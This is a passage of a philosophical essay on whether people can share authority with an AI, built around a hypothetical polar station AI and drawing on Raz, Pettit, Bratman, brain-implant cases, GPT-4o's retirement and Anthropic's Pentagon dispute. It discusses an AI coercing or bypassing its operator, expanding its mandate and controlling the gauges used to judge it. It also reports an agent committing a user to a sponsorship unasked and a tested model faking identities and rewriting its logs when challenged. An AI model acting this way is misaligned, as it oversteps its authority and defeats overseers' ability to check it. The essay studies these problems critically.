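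Whether a crew would accept such an appointment is a further question. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" for the widespread belief among people subject to power that its holder exercises it rightfully. Abiri argues that good performance does not guarantee this belief. Social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise should make the rules, that the rules and the reasons for them should take a form people can follow, and that anyone affected by a decision should get a real second look at it. These remedies would help at the station, but they bear on whether the crew will obey the AI, and the crew could misjudge how good it is.

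### A record she can judge

Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, because someone who cannot form reliable beliefs about whom to obey will benefit from obeying only by luck. Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work that suggest otherwise, and argues that Raz has to choose between the two positions. If Ana must have good grounds for believing that the AI qualifies as an authority, she stays self-reliant, since she uses her own judgment to decide whom to follow. If she doesn't need such grounds, the AI could have authority over her even when she has every reason to doubt that it does.

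Viehoff gives a good argument for requiring the grounds. An expert's authority is supposed to compensate for the subject's unreliability. If Ana were as bad at picking experts as she is at judging pumps, obeying the expert she picked would only replace her mistakes about pumps with mistakes about whom to obey. Viehoff thinks this problem defeats most claims by experts to rule a country, because citizens either cannot identify the right experts or have reason to follow different ones. Ana's problem is easier because she has one candidate to assess and many of its answers concern pumps.

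She could assess the AI's judgment by counting how often it is right when they disagree. If she can later check the answer to one question a day, they will disagree about 55 times in a winter of 240 days, and the AI will be right about 46 of those times. She needn't understand boilers to see the pattern, though after the first month she would have only about seven disagreements to judge from.

Her count is useful only if the AI does not supply both the forecasts and the results. If it reports that a pump will fail and later reports that the pump failed, she has only its word that the forecast was right. Some orders also prevent anyone from testing the forecasts behind them. When the AI has the crew replace a pump on Monday because it would have broken by Thursday, nobody learns whether it would have. Rost raises both problems about an AI far more capable than Ana's, which could alter events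 so thoroughly that people could not tell what would have happened without it, and could anticipate and shape the measures by which they judged it. At the station, control of the gauges would be enough to cause the first problem, even without superintelligence.

### Rost's test

Rost's larger claim is that theories of government have always assumed that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited role in government. The AI at least tries to do its job, people can override or dissolve the role, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost then assesses the arrangement against six necessary conditions drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

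| Dimension | What it requires | Result under radical asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible claim to authority, with reasons that people can assess | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to overseers, and sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, and disputed |
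| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI decides only what lower levels cannot handle | Structural failure; better design may fix it |
| Institutional resilience | The wider system can carry on if the AI fails | Structural failure; better design may fix it |

The asymmetry counts as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI independently well enough for the usual checks to work. Four dimensions then fail in ways that no AI design would fix.

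Two of the four failures look like familiar design problems. A single AI is a single point of failure, which several AIs checking one another might remedy. The AI's mandate would also tend to grow, which enforceable limits and an independent reviewer might prevent. Rost describes three ways it could grow, all of which could happen at the station. Ana might give the AI control of the food stores because the boilers have gone so well. The AI might exceed its powers during a fire, and the grateful crew might approve afterwards. Or it might point out, correctly, that laundry affects the water supply, which affects the heat.

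Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new theory. For legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they were warned about its limits. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, but a person could have understood them. A superintelligence's reasoning might be incomprehensible to people even if they could see every step, in which case citizens could not assess its justifications at all. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution that has too much power, but it is not obvious what to reform if the power comes from the gap in capability itself.

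Rost also argues that the checks would stop being independent. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. Under radical asymmetry, openness, answers and sanctions weaken together, because all three depend on whether overseers can judge what the AI has done. This seems to me the most valuable part of the analysis, and it applies on a small scale to Ana. Her rights to an explanation and an appeal are of little use if nobody, at the station or at home, can tell a sound order from an unsound one.

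Rost finds that the six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. Rost uses these results to answer the suspicion that a superintelligence was bound to fail dimensions taken from democratic and republican theory. They rebut the charge that nothing could pass, but they do not show that a follower of Raz has to accept every dimension. Rost also concedes that the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque.

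### Authority only where she can check

A defender of Raz's service view can argue that Ana need not be able to follow the AI's reasoning. Raz required that she do better by obeying the AI and be able to know this, so she needs to see its track record. Rost calls Raz's approach the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, and suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess its results.

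That limit fits the service view well, because the normal justification thesis grants authority subject by subject and person by person. The AI might have authority over Ana about pumps but not over a mechanic who knows those pumps better. It would have no authority over anyone about how much risk the research is worth, where no later gauge reading could show who was right.

The defender can also improve the record. The AI could write down its forecasts before the results came in, and Ana could read the results from instruments the AI does not control. To learn what happens when nobody follows the AI, she could pick one in ten of their low-stakes disagreements at random and act on her own view. Even if she did this with one in ten of all their disagreements, her accuracy would fall only from 95% to 93.5%.

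Republicans would still object that the AI controls the boilers. The defender can answer that an order may be binding even when whoever gives it has too much power, just as a doctor's good advice is still good if the doctor also owns the only road out of town. But in giving this answer, the defender concedes that the AI's accuracy does nothing to justify its control of the heat.

Limiting the AI to checkable matters would exclude one-time decisions, such as whether to abandon the main building for the hut, where its judgment might be most useful. Ana would have no record of how well it judges evacuations, and a winter of good forecasts about pumps is only indirect evidence. The programme could run simulated emergencies beforehand and count the AI's performance in them. Ana would then have to judge whether the simulations were close enough to a real emergency, and the AI might be the only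 one at the station able to tell her.

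## The view that acting together shares authority

Republicans and followers of Raz both treat Ana and the AI as separate parties to a decision. Philosophers of action often start instead from people doing something together. When two friends carry a piano downstairs, it would be odd to ask which of them had the authority to turn at the landing. If Ana and the AI run the station together like this, perhaps the station's decisions belong to both of them, even though one has much more power than the other.

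The view has two versions. In the first, Ana and the AI are partners in a shared activity, and a defender has to explain how unequal power affects a partnership. In the second, they are so closely coupled that they form a single hybrid agent, and a defender has to explain why one of them could not be directing everything the agent does.

### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman calls full partnership "shared cooperative activity" and set out its conditions in a 1992 article of that name. Each party must intend that they act together through plans that fit together. They must respond to each other as they go and be willing to help each other. All of this must be common knowledge between them, and neither may coerce the other. Suppose fuel runs low, and Ana and the AI close the laboratory wing on these terms, with the AI cutting the heat while the crew drain the pipes.

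Intending to act together takes more than intending that "we" do something. Bratman imagines someone who intends that "we" go to New York and plans to throw his companion into the car. The kidnapper's plan does not depend on what his companion intends. If the AI would close the wing whatever Ana decided, she is closer to the kidnapped companion than to a partner. The AI's power makes it easy to bypass her, though it does not force the AI to do so.

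Plans can fit together even if the parties have different reasons. The AI's reason may be to save fuel, while Ana's is to keep ice out of her instruments. Unequal power can make it easier for plans to fit, since a person with nowhere else to go will usually adjust her plans to those of whoever heats her room. Bratman requires only that both sides intend their plans to fit, so his condition can be met even if Ana does nearly all the adjusting.

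Responsiveness is weakened more, because the AI can adjust the heat every second as it follows the crew down the corridor, while Ana can respond only to the behaviour she notices, most of which she sees on screens the AI controls. This difference comes from the gap in knowledge and speed, so clearer displays or a slower AI would help.

Bratman describes a duet without mutual support, in which each singer would let the other flounder after a missed note. He thinks the two sing together intentionally but do not fully cooperate. The AI would be more supportive than these singers if it kept the heat on for another hour because the draining had gone slowly. Ana can be equally willing to help the AI, though she may not be able to tell when it needs help.

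Common knowledge is more fragile, because Ana has only the AI's word for what it intends to do with the fuel it saves. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on who should be liable when AI agents cause harm, recounts a case in which a person and an agent lacked such knowledge. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the goal, but the agent had never proposed the sponsorship to him. After the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

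Bratman's last condition rules out intentions that one party has coerced. If the AI threatens to let Ana's cabin go cold unless she agrees to close the wing, whatever they do next is not shared cooperative activity. But suppose the AI makes no threat, and Ana agrees because she remembers that the hut lasts ten days. The AI has not coerced her, so closing the wing could count as fully cooperative, even though Pettit would say that the AI dominates her. They could both be right, because Bratman is describing how two parties carry out an activity and Pettit is describing what one of them could do to the other.

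Unequal power therefore damages only some parts of a partnership. A threat ends cooperation outright, and control of the gauges undermines common knowledge and responsiveness, but the parties can still intend to act together, make their plans fit and be willing to help. In *Shared Agency* (2014), Bratman limits his theory to small groups of adults with no asymmetric authority among them, so he did not mean it to cover a case quite like this. The theory is also an account of what cooperation is, not of who has the right to decide.

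### Commitments that neither party may cancel

Margaret Gilbert's theory is more useful on rights. In her best-known example, two people are walking together and one strides ahead without a word. The other is entitled to object, which she would not be if they were strangers who happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert explains this entitlement by a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together to doing something as a body. A party to a joint commitment may not cancel it just by changing her mind, as she could a private decision. She needs the other's agreement, and each owes it to the other to do her part.

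This is probably the best argument that acting together shares authority. Suppose Ana and the AI jointly committed themselves in March to keeping the laboratory open until midwinter. The AI would have no right to drop the plan in May without Ana's agreement, even if it had found a better use for the fuel. She would be entitled to refuse even if she knew less than the AI. She would therefore have a recognised say in at least one matter, whether the plan continues.

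But a right to object would not enable Ana to keep the wing warm. Neither of them may cancel the commitment alone, though only the AI could do so without facing consequences. Ana would have formal authority over whether the plan continued, while the AI would have real authority.

Joint commitments also bind people who were coerced into them, as Gilbert argued in "Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation" (1993). If the AI got Ana's agreement by threatening her, she would still owe it conformity in Gilbert's sense, though she might have a moral reason strong enough to justify breaking her word. The theory still applies when power is unequal because it does not require the parties to have become committed fairly. That makes it a poor test of whether Ana should be content with her share of the authority.

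### Hierarchy inside a shared plan

Most large joint activities have someone in charge. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, describe a ship's crew in a storm. The captain knows they are heading for a safe harbour, the first mate turns this goal into tasks, and the sailors haul ropes without seeing the whole plan. They are acting together, although one of them gives the orders.

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro explains how this is possible, mainly in *Legality* (2011) and "Massively Shared Agency" (2014). He drops the requirement that every participant intend the joint activity. Many people do their part for the pay and do not care whether the whole thing succeeds. In his account, a shared plan unites them. Somebody designs the plan with the group in mind, the members can find out what it requires of them, and they accept it, meaning that they commit to doing their own parts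 and letting others do theirs. They can accept a plan without thinking it is a good one.

Authority is then useful because a large group cannot settle every detail by discussion, and its members will often disagree about what to do. If they accept a plan that lets a supervisor fill in the details, her orders make their separate plans fit together. The AI and the crew could therefore still act together even if the AI issued every instruction about heating and the crew followed them all.

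Shapiro's account defends joint action against the objection that Ana and the AI are unequal, but it also weakens the claim that joint action shares authority. A deckhand helps bring the ship into harbour but has no say in which harbour. Likewise, Ana could take part in every activity at the station while the AI made every decision about them. Whether she has a say depends on the contents of the plan and on who can change it. The programme at home wrote the standing orders, so on Shapiro's account Ana and the AI may be less like partners than like two employees who disagree with each other but work for the same employer.

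A plan can still limit whoever is in charge. If the standing orders let the AI schedule the boilers but reserve the choice of experiments for Ana, an AI that closed the laboratory to simplify its schedule would violate the plan. Ana's share of the authority would come from the clause reserving that choice for her, and she would have it even if she and the AI never cooperated.

### Whether an AI can be a partner at all

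All of this assumes that an AI can be a party to a joint action, which Yao denies. In Yao's view, current AI systems do not form intentions about what "we" will do, cannot hold commitments that others can enforce, and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. They produce a "functional illusion" of shared activity by adjusting to feedback, dividing a goal into steps and keeping track of a long conversation. According to Yao, the legal risk arises because people respond to this illusion by trusting the systems more and checking them less.

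Even so, Yao finds Bratman's theory useful for working out what went wrong between a person and an agent. Sometimes the person sets the goal and the AI works out the steps. At other times the AI decides what to do and the person carries it out, as when lawyers in a New York case filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One incident can contain both. If Ana asks the AI to save a tenth of the fuel and it picks the wing to close, she has set the goal. If it then sends two mechanics to drain the pipes there, it has decided what to do and they carry it out. Going through a winter's decisions stage by stage would show how far people and the AI had acted jointly in practice.

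Yao's main evidence for such a review is the log of the interaction, which is useful only if the AI cannot rewrite it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

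Zhang and Varshney have a deeper objection. Following the philosopher Ben Laurence, they argue that a sailor who doesn't know the plan can still act intentionally by deferring to someone who does. If a passenger asks why he is hauling on a rope, he can send her to the mate. But they hold that this works only between people who recognise each other as conscious subjects, each aware of the other's understanding of what they are doing. In their view, an AI lacks consciousness, so a person who defers to it has nobody to defer to, and a better simulation of a partner would not help. On this account, a mechanic who drains the pipes because the AI told him to is more like someone obeying a smoke alarm than like a sailor obeying the mate.

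The objection assumes that an AI is not conscious and that joint action requires consciousness on both sides. Someone who thinks functional conditions are enough for joint action will reject the second premise and can leave the first open. The philosopher Christian List, for instance, defines an intentional agent much as Pettit does, by its representations, its goals and its capacity to act on them. Fourie reports that List thinks electronic "hardware" can realise agency just as biological and social hardware can. This fits well with Salomone-Sehr's account of joint action, which requires only that activities conform to a plan that helps explain them. Deborah Tollefsen also argued in 2005 that toddlers play games together long before they can manage the thoughts about other people's thoughts that Bratman's conditions seem to require.

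Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe what a functional partner would have to do. Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum between 2002 and 2005. Partners may be unsure whether the other wants to take part, how they will go about it, and whether they both know that they agree. In their design, Rackham would therefore announce what it expected of the visitor, check that he was following, and show by small movements that it was still committed to matching his pace. If he stopped, it would turn, wait, and then ask whether everything was all right. If it went too fast and he shouted "Wait for me!", it would apologise and slow down. They had not yet built this design into a robot when they published it.

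An AI that did all this at the station would be a good colleague in most of the ways that matter during a shift. It would tell the crew before changing the plan, notice when someone fell behind, and correct its mistakes. So the functional answer seems sound as an account of coordination.

It is less convincing about obligation. Fernandez Castro and colleagues themselves distinguish a prediction, whose failure only surprises people, from an expectation, whose failure entitles them to demand an explanation. Engineers can make a robot apologise when it breaks such an expectation, but the apology does not show that the robot owed anyone anything. If the AI cannot owe Ana its part in a joint commitment, her claim must be against the programme. Her partnership with the AI is then a working relationship that gives her no rights against the AI.

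### One agent with two parts

A defender of the hybrid version can avoid the question of whether the AI is a partner, because a part of an agent does not have to be an agent. The best-known argument for hybrid agents is in "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They compare Inga, who remembers the address of a museum, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks it up in a notebook. Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it without thinking. They argue that it does for him what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind.

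If by June Ana consults the AI before almost every decision and no longer questions what it tells her, its forecasts might be as much a part of her thinking as the notebook is of Otto's. But unlike the notebook, which Otto wrote himself, the AI revises its own entries and decides which ones Ana sees. It could therefore be part of her mind by this standard and still determine most of what she concludes.

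Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, accepts that a device can meet the usual criteria for being part of a person's mind and still manipulate her. He responds by putting the protection of the biological person first, including against her own device. Protecting the device from outside interference comes second, because any moral standing it has derives from hers. This order is sensible, and it would be unnecessary if belonging to one mind meant that the person and the device shared authority.

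Many philosophers now treat extension as a matter of degree. According to Cassinadri, they consider how reliable and durable the tool is, how far the person trusts it and how fast information flows between them, and one of them adds how hard the tool would be to replace and how dependent the person is on it. If the hut burned down, the AI would become harder to replace and Ana more dependent on it, so by those two measures the pair would be closer to a single mind. By Emerson's equation, the same fire would increase the AI's power over her, so unity that rises with dependence cannot be evidence that Ana and the AI share authority.

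### Group agents and who steers them

A company or a court can also count as one agent, and here too something has to unify it. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives the standard account, which starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose the programme had put the chief mechanic on a committee with Ana and the AI, and the three voted as follows.

| | The fuel is short | If the fuel is short, the wing should close | The wing should close |
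|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | No | No |
| **The AI** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **The mechanic** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To behave as a single agent, the committee needs a procedure that prevents this inconsistency. It could vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, but then the wing would close even though two of the three committee members think it should stay open. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group can have a view of its own that can't be determined by counting its members' opinions on the same question.

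The example also shows that the outcome can depend on the choice of procedure. If the committee votes directly on whether to close the wing, Ana wins by two votes to one. If it votes on the premises, the AI wins. The committee is equally united either way, so whoever draws up the agenda can steer its decision.

List and Pettit also proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat the members equally, treat every proposition in the same way, and still guarantee that the group's judgments on connected questions like these are complete and consistent. One way to get that guarantee is to stop treating the members equally. If the AI's opinions simply became the committee's opinions, the committee would never contradict itself. A dictatorship can therefore be a coherent group agent, which means that Ana and the AI could be one agent because Ana's opinions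 no longer affected the committee's judgments.

Some philosophers do not believe in group agents. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie summarises, argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. If he is right, "the pair decided" is shorthand for something that Ana or the AI did, and we still have to ask who steers. Those who believe in group agents have to answer that question too, and also say who can dissolve the group, since a firm can be a single agent until its owners wind it up.

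### Six people with a device in their heads

People have already lived with something close to a hybrid agent. In Australia, the American company NeuroVista ran the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Surgeons laid electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest, which sent data to a handheld device. An algorithm trained on each patient's brain activity warned of a coming seizure with lights and a beep. The system only gave advice, and the patient decided whether to take medication, lie down or carry on.

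Fifteen people received the implant. Frederic Gilbert (not Margaret Gilbert), Cook and colleagues interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017) about how it had changed their sense of themselves. Four said it had given them more confidence or control. One could now "push on" with what he wanted to do, and another said she could bathe and bake safely. A fifth ignored the warnings and went on as before. The sixth became depressed. She felt she had lost control of what she was going to do because the device was always beeping and always red, and although she had never thought of herself as an epileptic, she now felt sick all the time.

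Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22 after seizures had ended her hopes of becoming a dancer, has described a similar experience under her own name. The Star's *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (2023) reports that the device went off almost constantly and that she thought it was malfunctioning. It was working correctly and, according to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, detecting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head. She did not think anyone at the company took her complaints seriously, and she was enormously relieved when surgeons removed the device.

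The trial suggests that close coupling is not enough to make a person and a device one agent. Cassinadri points out that the estranged patient's implant was as close to her brain, as constantly active and as important to her mental life as the implants of patients who welcomed them. He thinks a device becomes part of someone's self only if she also experiences it as part of herself and can judge whether it serves her aims. He partly attributes the patients' different reactions to their attitudes to the illness, since those who had accepted their epilepsy found it easier to trust a machine that kept reminding them of it.

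Feeling in control is also weak evidence of having it. Gilbert and colleagues caution that six interviews cannot be generalised and that self-reports do not show whether the patients judged their own abilities accurately. They say one patient's feeling that nothing could stop her may have been a distortion. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes interviews with nine users of other brain-computer interfaces, who tended to blame themselves when the system made a mistake. After an error, one user was cross with himself for not concentrating. People can apparently feel that they did something a machine did, so Ana's sense that she and the AI decide everything as one would not show which of them was deciding.

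### Rita Leggett

Rita Leggett, a NeuroVista patient, came as close as anybody has to the hybrid agent that philosophers describe. "We were calibrated together," she said of her implant. "We became one." She had had epilepsy since birth and received the device in November 2010, at 49. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* recounts that the first warning came while she was at the hairdresser. She had about fifteen minutes, enough to walk home and get into bed. Later she took medication whenever the warning light came on, and the seizures stopped. The device worked this well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial.

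She lost it because NeuroVista ran out of money. The company had spent seventy million dollars and could not find enough new investors. In 2013 her neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out. Without the company, nobody would be there to help if the battery ran down, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to prevent the removal. Six years after the operation, she still cried when a journalist asked her about it.

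Her case separates three things that the phrase "hybrid agent" tends to combine. She and the device were about as united as a person and a machine have ever been. She also made the daily decisions. She turned off the beep because it was too loud, decided each time whether to take a pill, and left the handheld unit behind when she walked down the aisle at her wedding. But she could not keep the arrangement going, because it would end if the company failed, even though the company had never made any of those decisions.

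Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, argue that removing her implant violated her "neurorights", a proposed set of rights over one's own brain and mind. She lost control over some of her mental functions, and the lack of support pressured her to accept surgery, because refusing would have exposed her to harm. In their view, the removal also damaged her mental integrity and the continuity of her identity. Their claim that her rights were violated does not depend on whether the implant was part of her mind. If it was, she lost part of herself, and if it was only a tool, she still lost something her abilities depended on. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a case study based on interviews over six years, describes lasting trauma after the removal and, a little more cautiously, calls the case "potential evidence"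 that someone had infringed her rights.

In other accounts, the removal looks more like something she had agreed to. Participants in such trials may sign forms stating that the device will be removed when the study ends, and Zhao and Lin treat Leggett's case as a precedent for what happens when people feel differently after signing. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes the people involved as sympathetic and reports that they let her keep the implant for as long as possible, and that she travelled to Melbourne with her husband for the operation. It does not describe doctors overruling her, and in its account she went along with a removal that the company's failure had made inevitable.

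These accounts conflict less than they seem to. She could have agreed in 2010 to an eventual removal and gone to the hospital in 2013 without being forced, yet still have had no acceptable alternative. Whether agreement in those circumstances is valid depends on what consent requires. It is also difficult to say who, if anyone, violated her rights. Her doctors could not maintain the implant alone, and the company no longer existed. Cassinadri and Ienca reply that the duty should fall on sponsors and investigators from the start. International guidelines already call for continued access to treatments that have helped trial participants, but sponsors have no legal obligation to maintain an implant unless the trial agreement requires it.

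The evidence of lasting harm is also thin. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications on removing neural implants and found that most discussed infections and other medical complications. Only a few looked at patients' emotions or identity, and those generally had no thorough psychological assessment from before the operation for comparison. Leggett's own view was mixed. Living with the device had taught her to notice the odd feeling that comes before a seizure, and she now takes a pill when she has it, sometimes after asking her husband what he thinks. By 2020 she was free of seizures without the implant. She still called losing it terrible and said she would love another.

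Zhao and Lin propose letting patients leave a study and keep the device, with continuing support. That would have given Leggett the say she lacked, but only if someone had set aside money for the batteries before the company failed.

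## The view that authority lies with whoever controls the AI

Rita Leggett made the daily decisions about her implant, but she lost the implant when its manufacturer ran out of money. On a fourth view of authority, her situation is typical. According to this view, an AI is a means by which a company or state exercises power, so Ana cannot share authority with the station's AI. If she shares authority with anyone, it is with the programme at home.

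The argument starts from delegation. A consular clerk may decide hundreds of visa applications a year with considerable discretion, but her authority is delegated by the state, which wrote the rules, can change them, and can dismiss her. The station's AI may choose ten thousand valve settings in a day, but the programme chose its goals and which valves it may adjust, so its discretion over the details gives it no authority of its own.

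Shariff makes a similar claim about companies in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026). When a company gives work to AI agents, people inside it continue to struggle for power, and the leverage moves to whoever sets the agents' objectives and permissions. Shariff adds that a company's written rules, its actual habits and its software permissions can come to differ because different teams maintain them. Ana's standing orders might require her agreement before the laboratory wing closes, while the AI's software lets it close the wing without asking. In that case, the engineer who set the permissions has decided whether the AI needs her agreement, perhaps without having read the standing orders. Shariff has not yet tested the framework in a real organisation.

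There is also a practical reason to attribute authority to the people who control an AI. A court can fine a company and voters can remove a minister, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold a model to account. If Ana accepted that "the AI decided" to close her laboratory, the people who told it to put fuel savings first would never have to explain that choice.

### How people hold power through a machine

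Lazar supplies most of the theory behind this view. If the programme directs the AI, then the AI's power over Ana's prospects, options and beliefs belongs to the programme. Some of this power needs no threat or penalty. For example, locking the laboratory makes it impossible for her to work there. For Lazar, choosing which forecasts she sees first also counts as power, even if every forecast is true.

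Automation tends to increase the degree, scope and concentration of power for whoever controls it. A penalty that software applies every time influences people more than one that an official may never impose. As people rely on software for more of what they do, its owners can affect more of their choices. Lazar illustrates concentration with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Previously, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

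Lazar argues that one party's power over another always raises an objection, because it threatens the weaker party's freedom, her standing as an equal, and people's ability to govern themselves together. Using the power for good results (the "what" standard) may outweigh the objection. To answer it fully, the powerful party must also use its power in the right way (the "how" standard) and be the right party to have it (the "who" standard). The "how" standard requires treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting them contest decisions and remove those who persistently misuse their power. Under the "who" standard, the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

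The programme might ration the station's fuel perfectly and still fail two of the three standards. If it gives Ana no reasons and no way to appeal, it fails on "how". It may also fail on "who", because its decisions affect the crew day and night, which gives them a strong claim to a say in those decisions.

The usual version of this view overlooks that controlling an AI brings power but not a right to decide. A hacker who took over the boilers would control the AI completely but have no authority over anyone. The more defensible claim is that the AI has no authority of its own, and that whether its controller has any depends on the "how" and "who" standards.

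### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

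People who then selected GPT-4o did not always get it. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service might switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. The menu gave users a formal choice, but OpenAI controlled which model answered.

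On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and liked its warmth. It added that its newer models now had better personalities and were more helpful with creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

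Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 13% of the posts showed practical dependence on GPT-4o, for example in a creative business, about 27% showed emotional attachment, and about 6% showed both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories, so these figures probably understate how common such feelings were among the protesters. They are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general, since people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post.

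Lai also asked what turned private grievances into demands about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or a say in the platform's decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others. This language was about twice as common in posts that explicitly described the removal of choice as in the rest. Mentioning a loss of choice had no clear link with expressing grief or betrayal.

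The evidence for this link is thin, however. Most of the doubling comes from the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also made claims about rights. Posts that mentioned the removal of choice in milder terms were no more likely to make such claims than posts that barely mentioned it. Since the average account contributed about four posts, a few angry people could have written many of the 16. A computer also sorted the posts by matching words, and someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on her is already close to complaining about her rights. Lai presents the numbers as associations and treats the jump among the 31 posts as suggestive, though in the paper's summary Lai calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst".

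Wu covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 original posts in several languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, for the formal coding. Besides wanting access, users argued about whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable, and they made specific demands about how the company should manage such changes. Wu concludes that a model can succeed another technically without replacing it for the people who used it. The posts all came from the protesters' own hashtag, so they show what the objectors wanted but not how many people agreed.

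Companion chatbots seem to create similar dependence. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to be from teenagers. They argue that subscriptions, outages and model changes can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence on a company. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect users from grief or guilt.

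The history of GPT-4o supports the view that authority lies with whoever controls the AI. The model affected people's work and moods for well over a year, but it had no part in OpenAI's decisions to withdraw, restore and retire it. A user who felt that she and GPT-4o ran her business together found out in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew the older model, that their partnership depended on OpenAI.

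Whether OpenAI did anything wrong is a separate question. A company cannot maintain every old model for ever, and a restaurant can take a dish off the menu without consulting its regulars. That comparison is fair for someone who used GPT-4o to plan holidays, but it gets weaker the more a person's work or health depended on the model. By Lazar's standards, the second withdrawal was better than the first because OpenAI gave users notice and reasons. Users had no recognised say in either withdrawal. They changed the company's mind in August, so they had influence, but OpenAI was free to ignore them the next time.

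Ana could face the same problem in June if the programme used the satellite link to replace the station's AI with a better one. By then she might have spent three months recording who was right when she and the AI disagreed. That record would describe a system that no longer existed, and her reason for deferring to the new one would be the programme's word that it was better.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

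ChatGPT's users could do little to OpenAI except complain or leave. The Pentagon has far more power over its suppliers, and in 2026 it argued in court that an AI company's influence over its own model endangered national security.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

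In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He set a deadline, and Anthropic refused to change its position. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from defence work.

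Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the official justification in a memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If he had been right, Anthropic would have been much like Pettit's doorkeeper, who can shut a door at any moment.

But the evidence in the California case showed that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. The two restrictions were contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing on a deployed model. To change Claude, it would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before using. The government dropped the claim about a back door but still argued that it could not trust the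 company that trained the model.

Two courts then reached different results about two designations, which Hegseth had made under different statutes.

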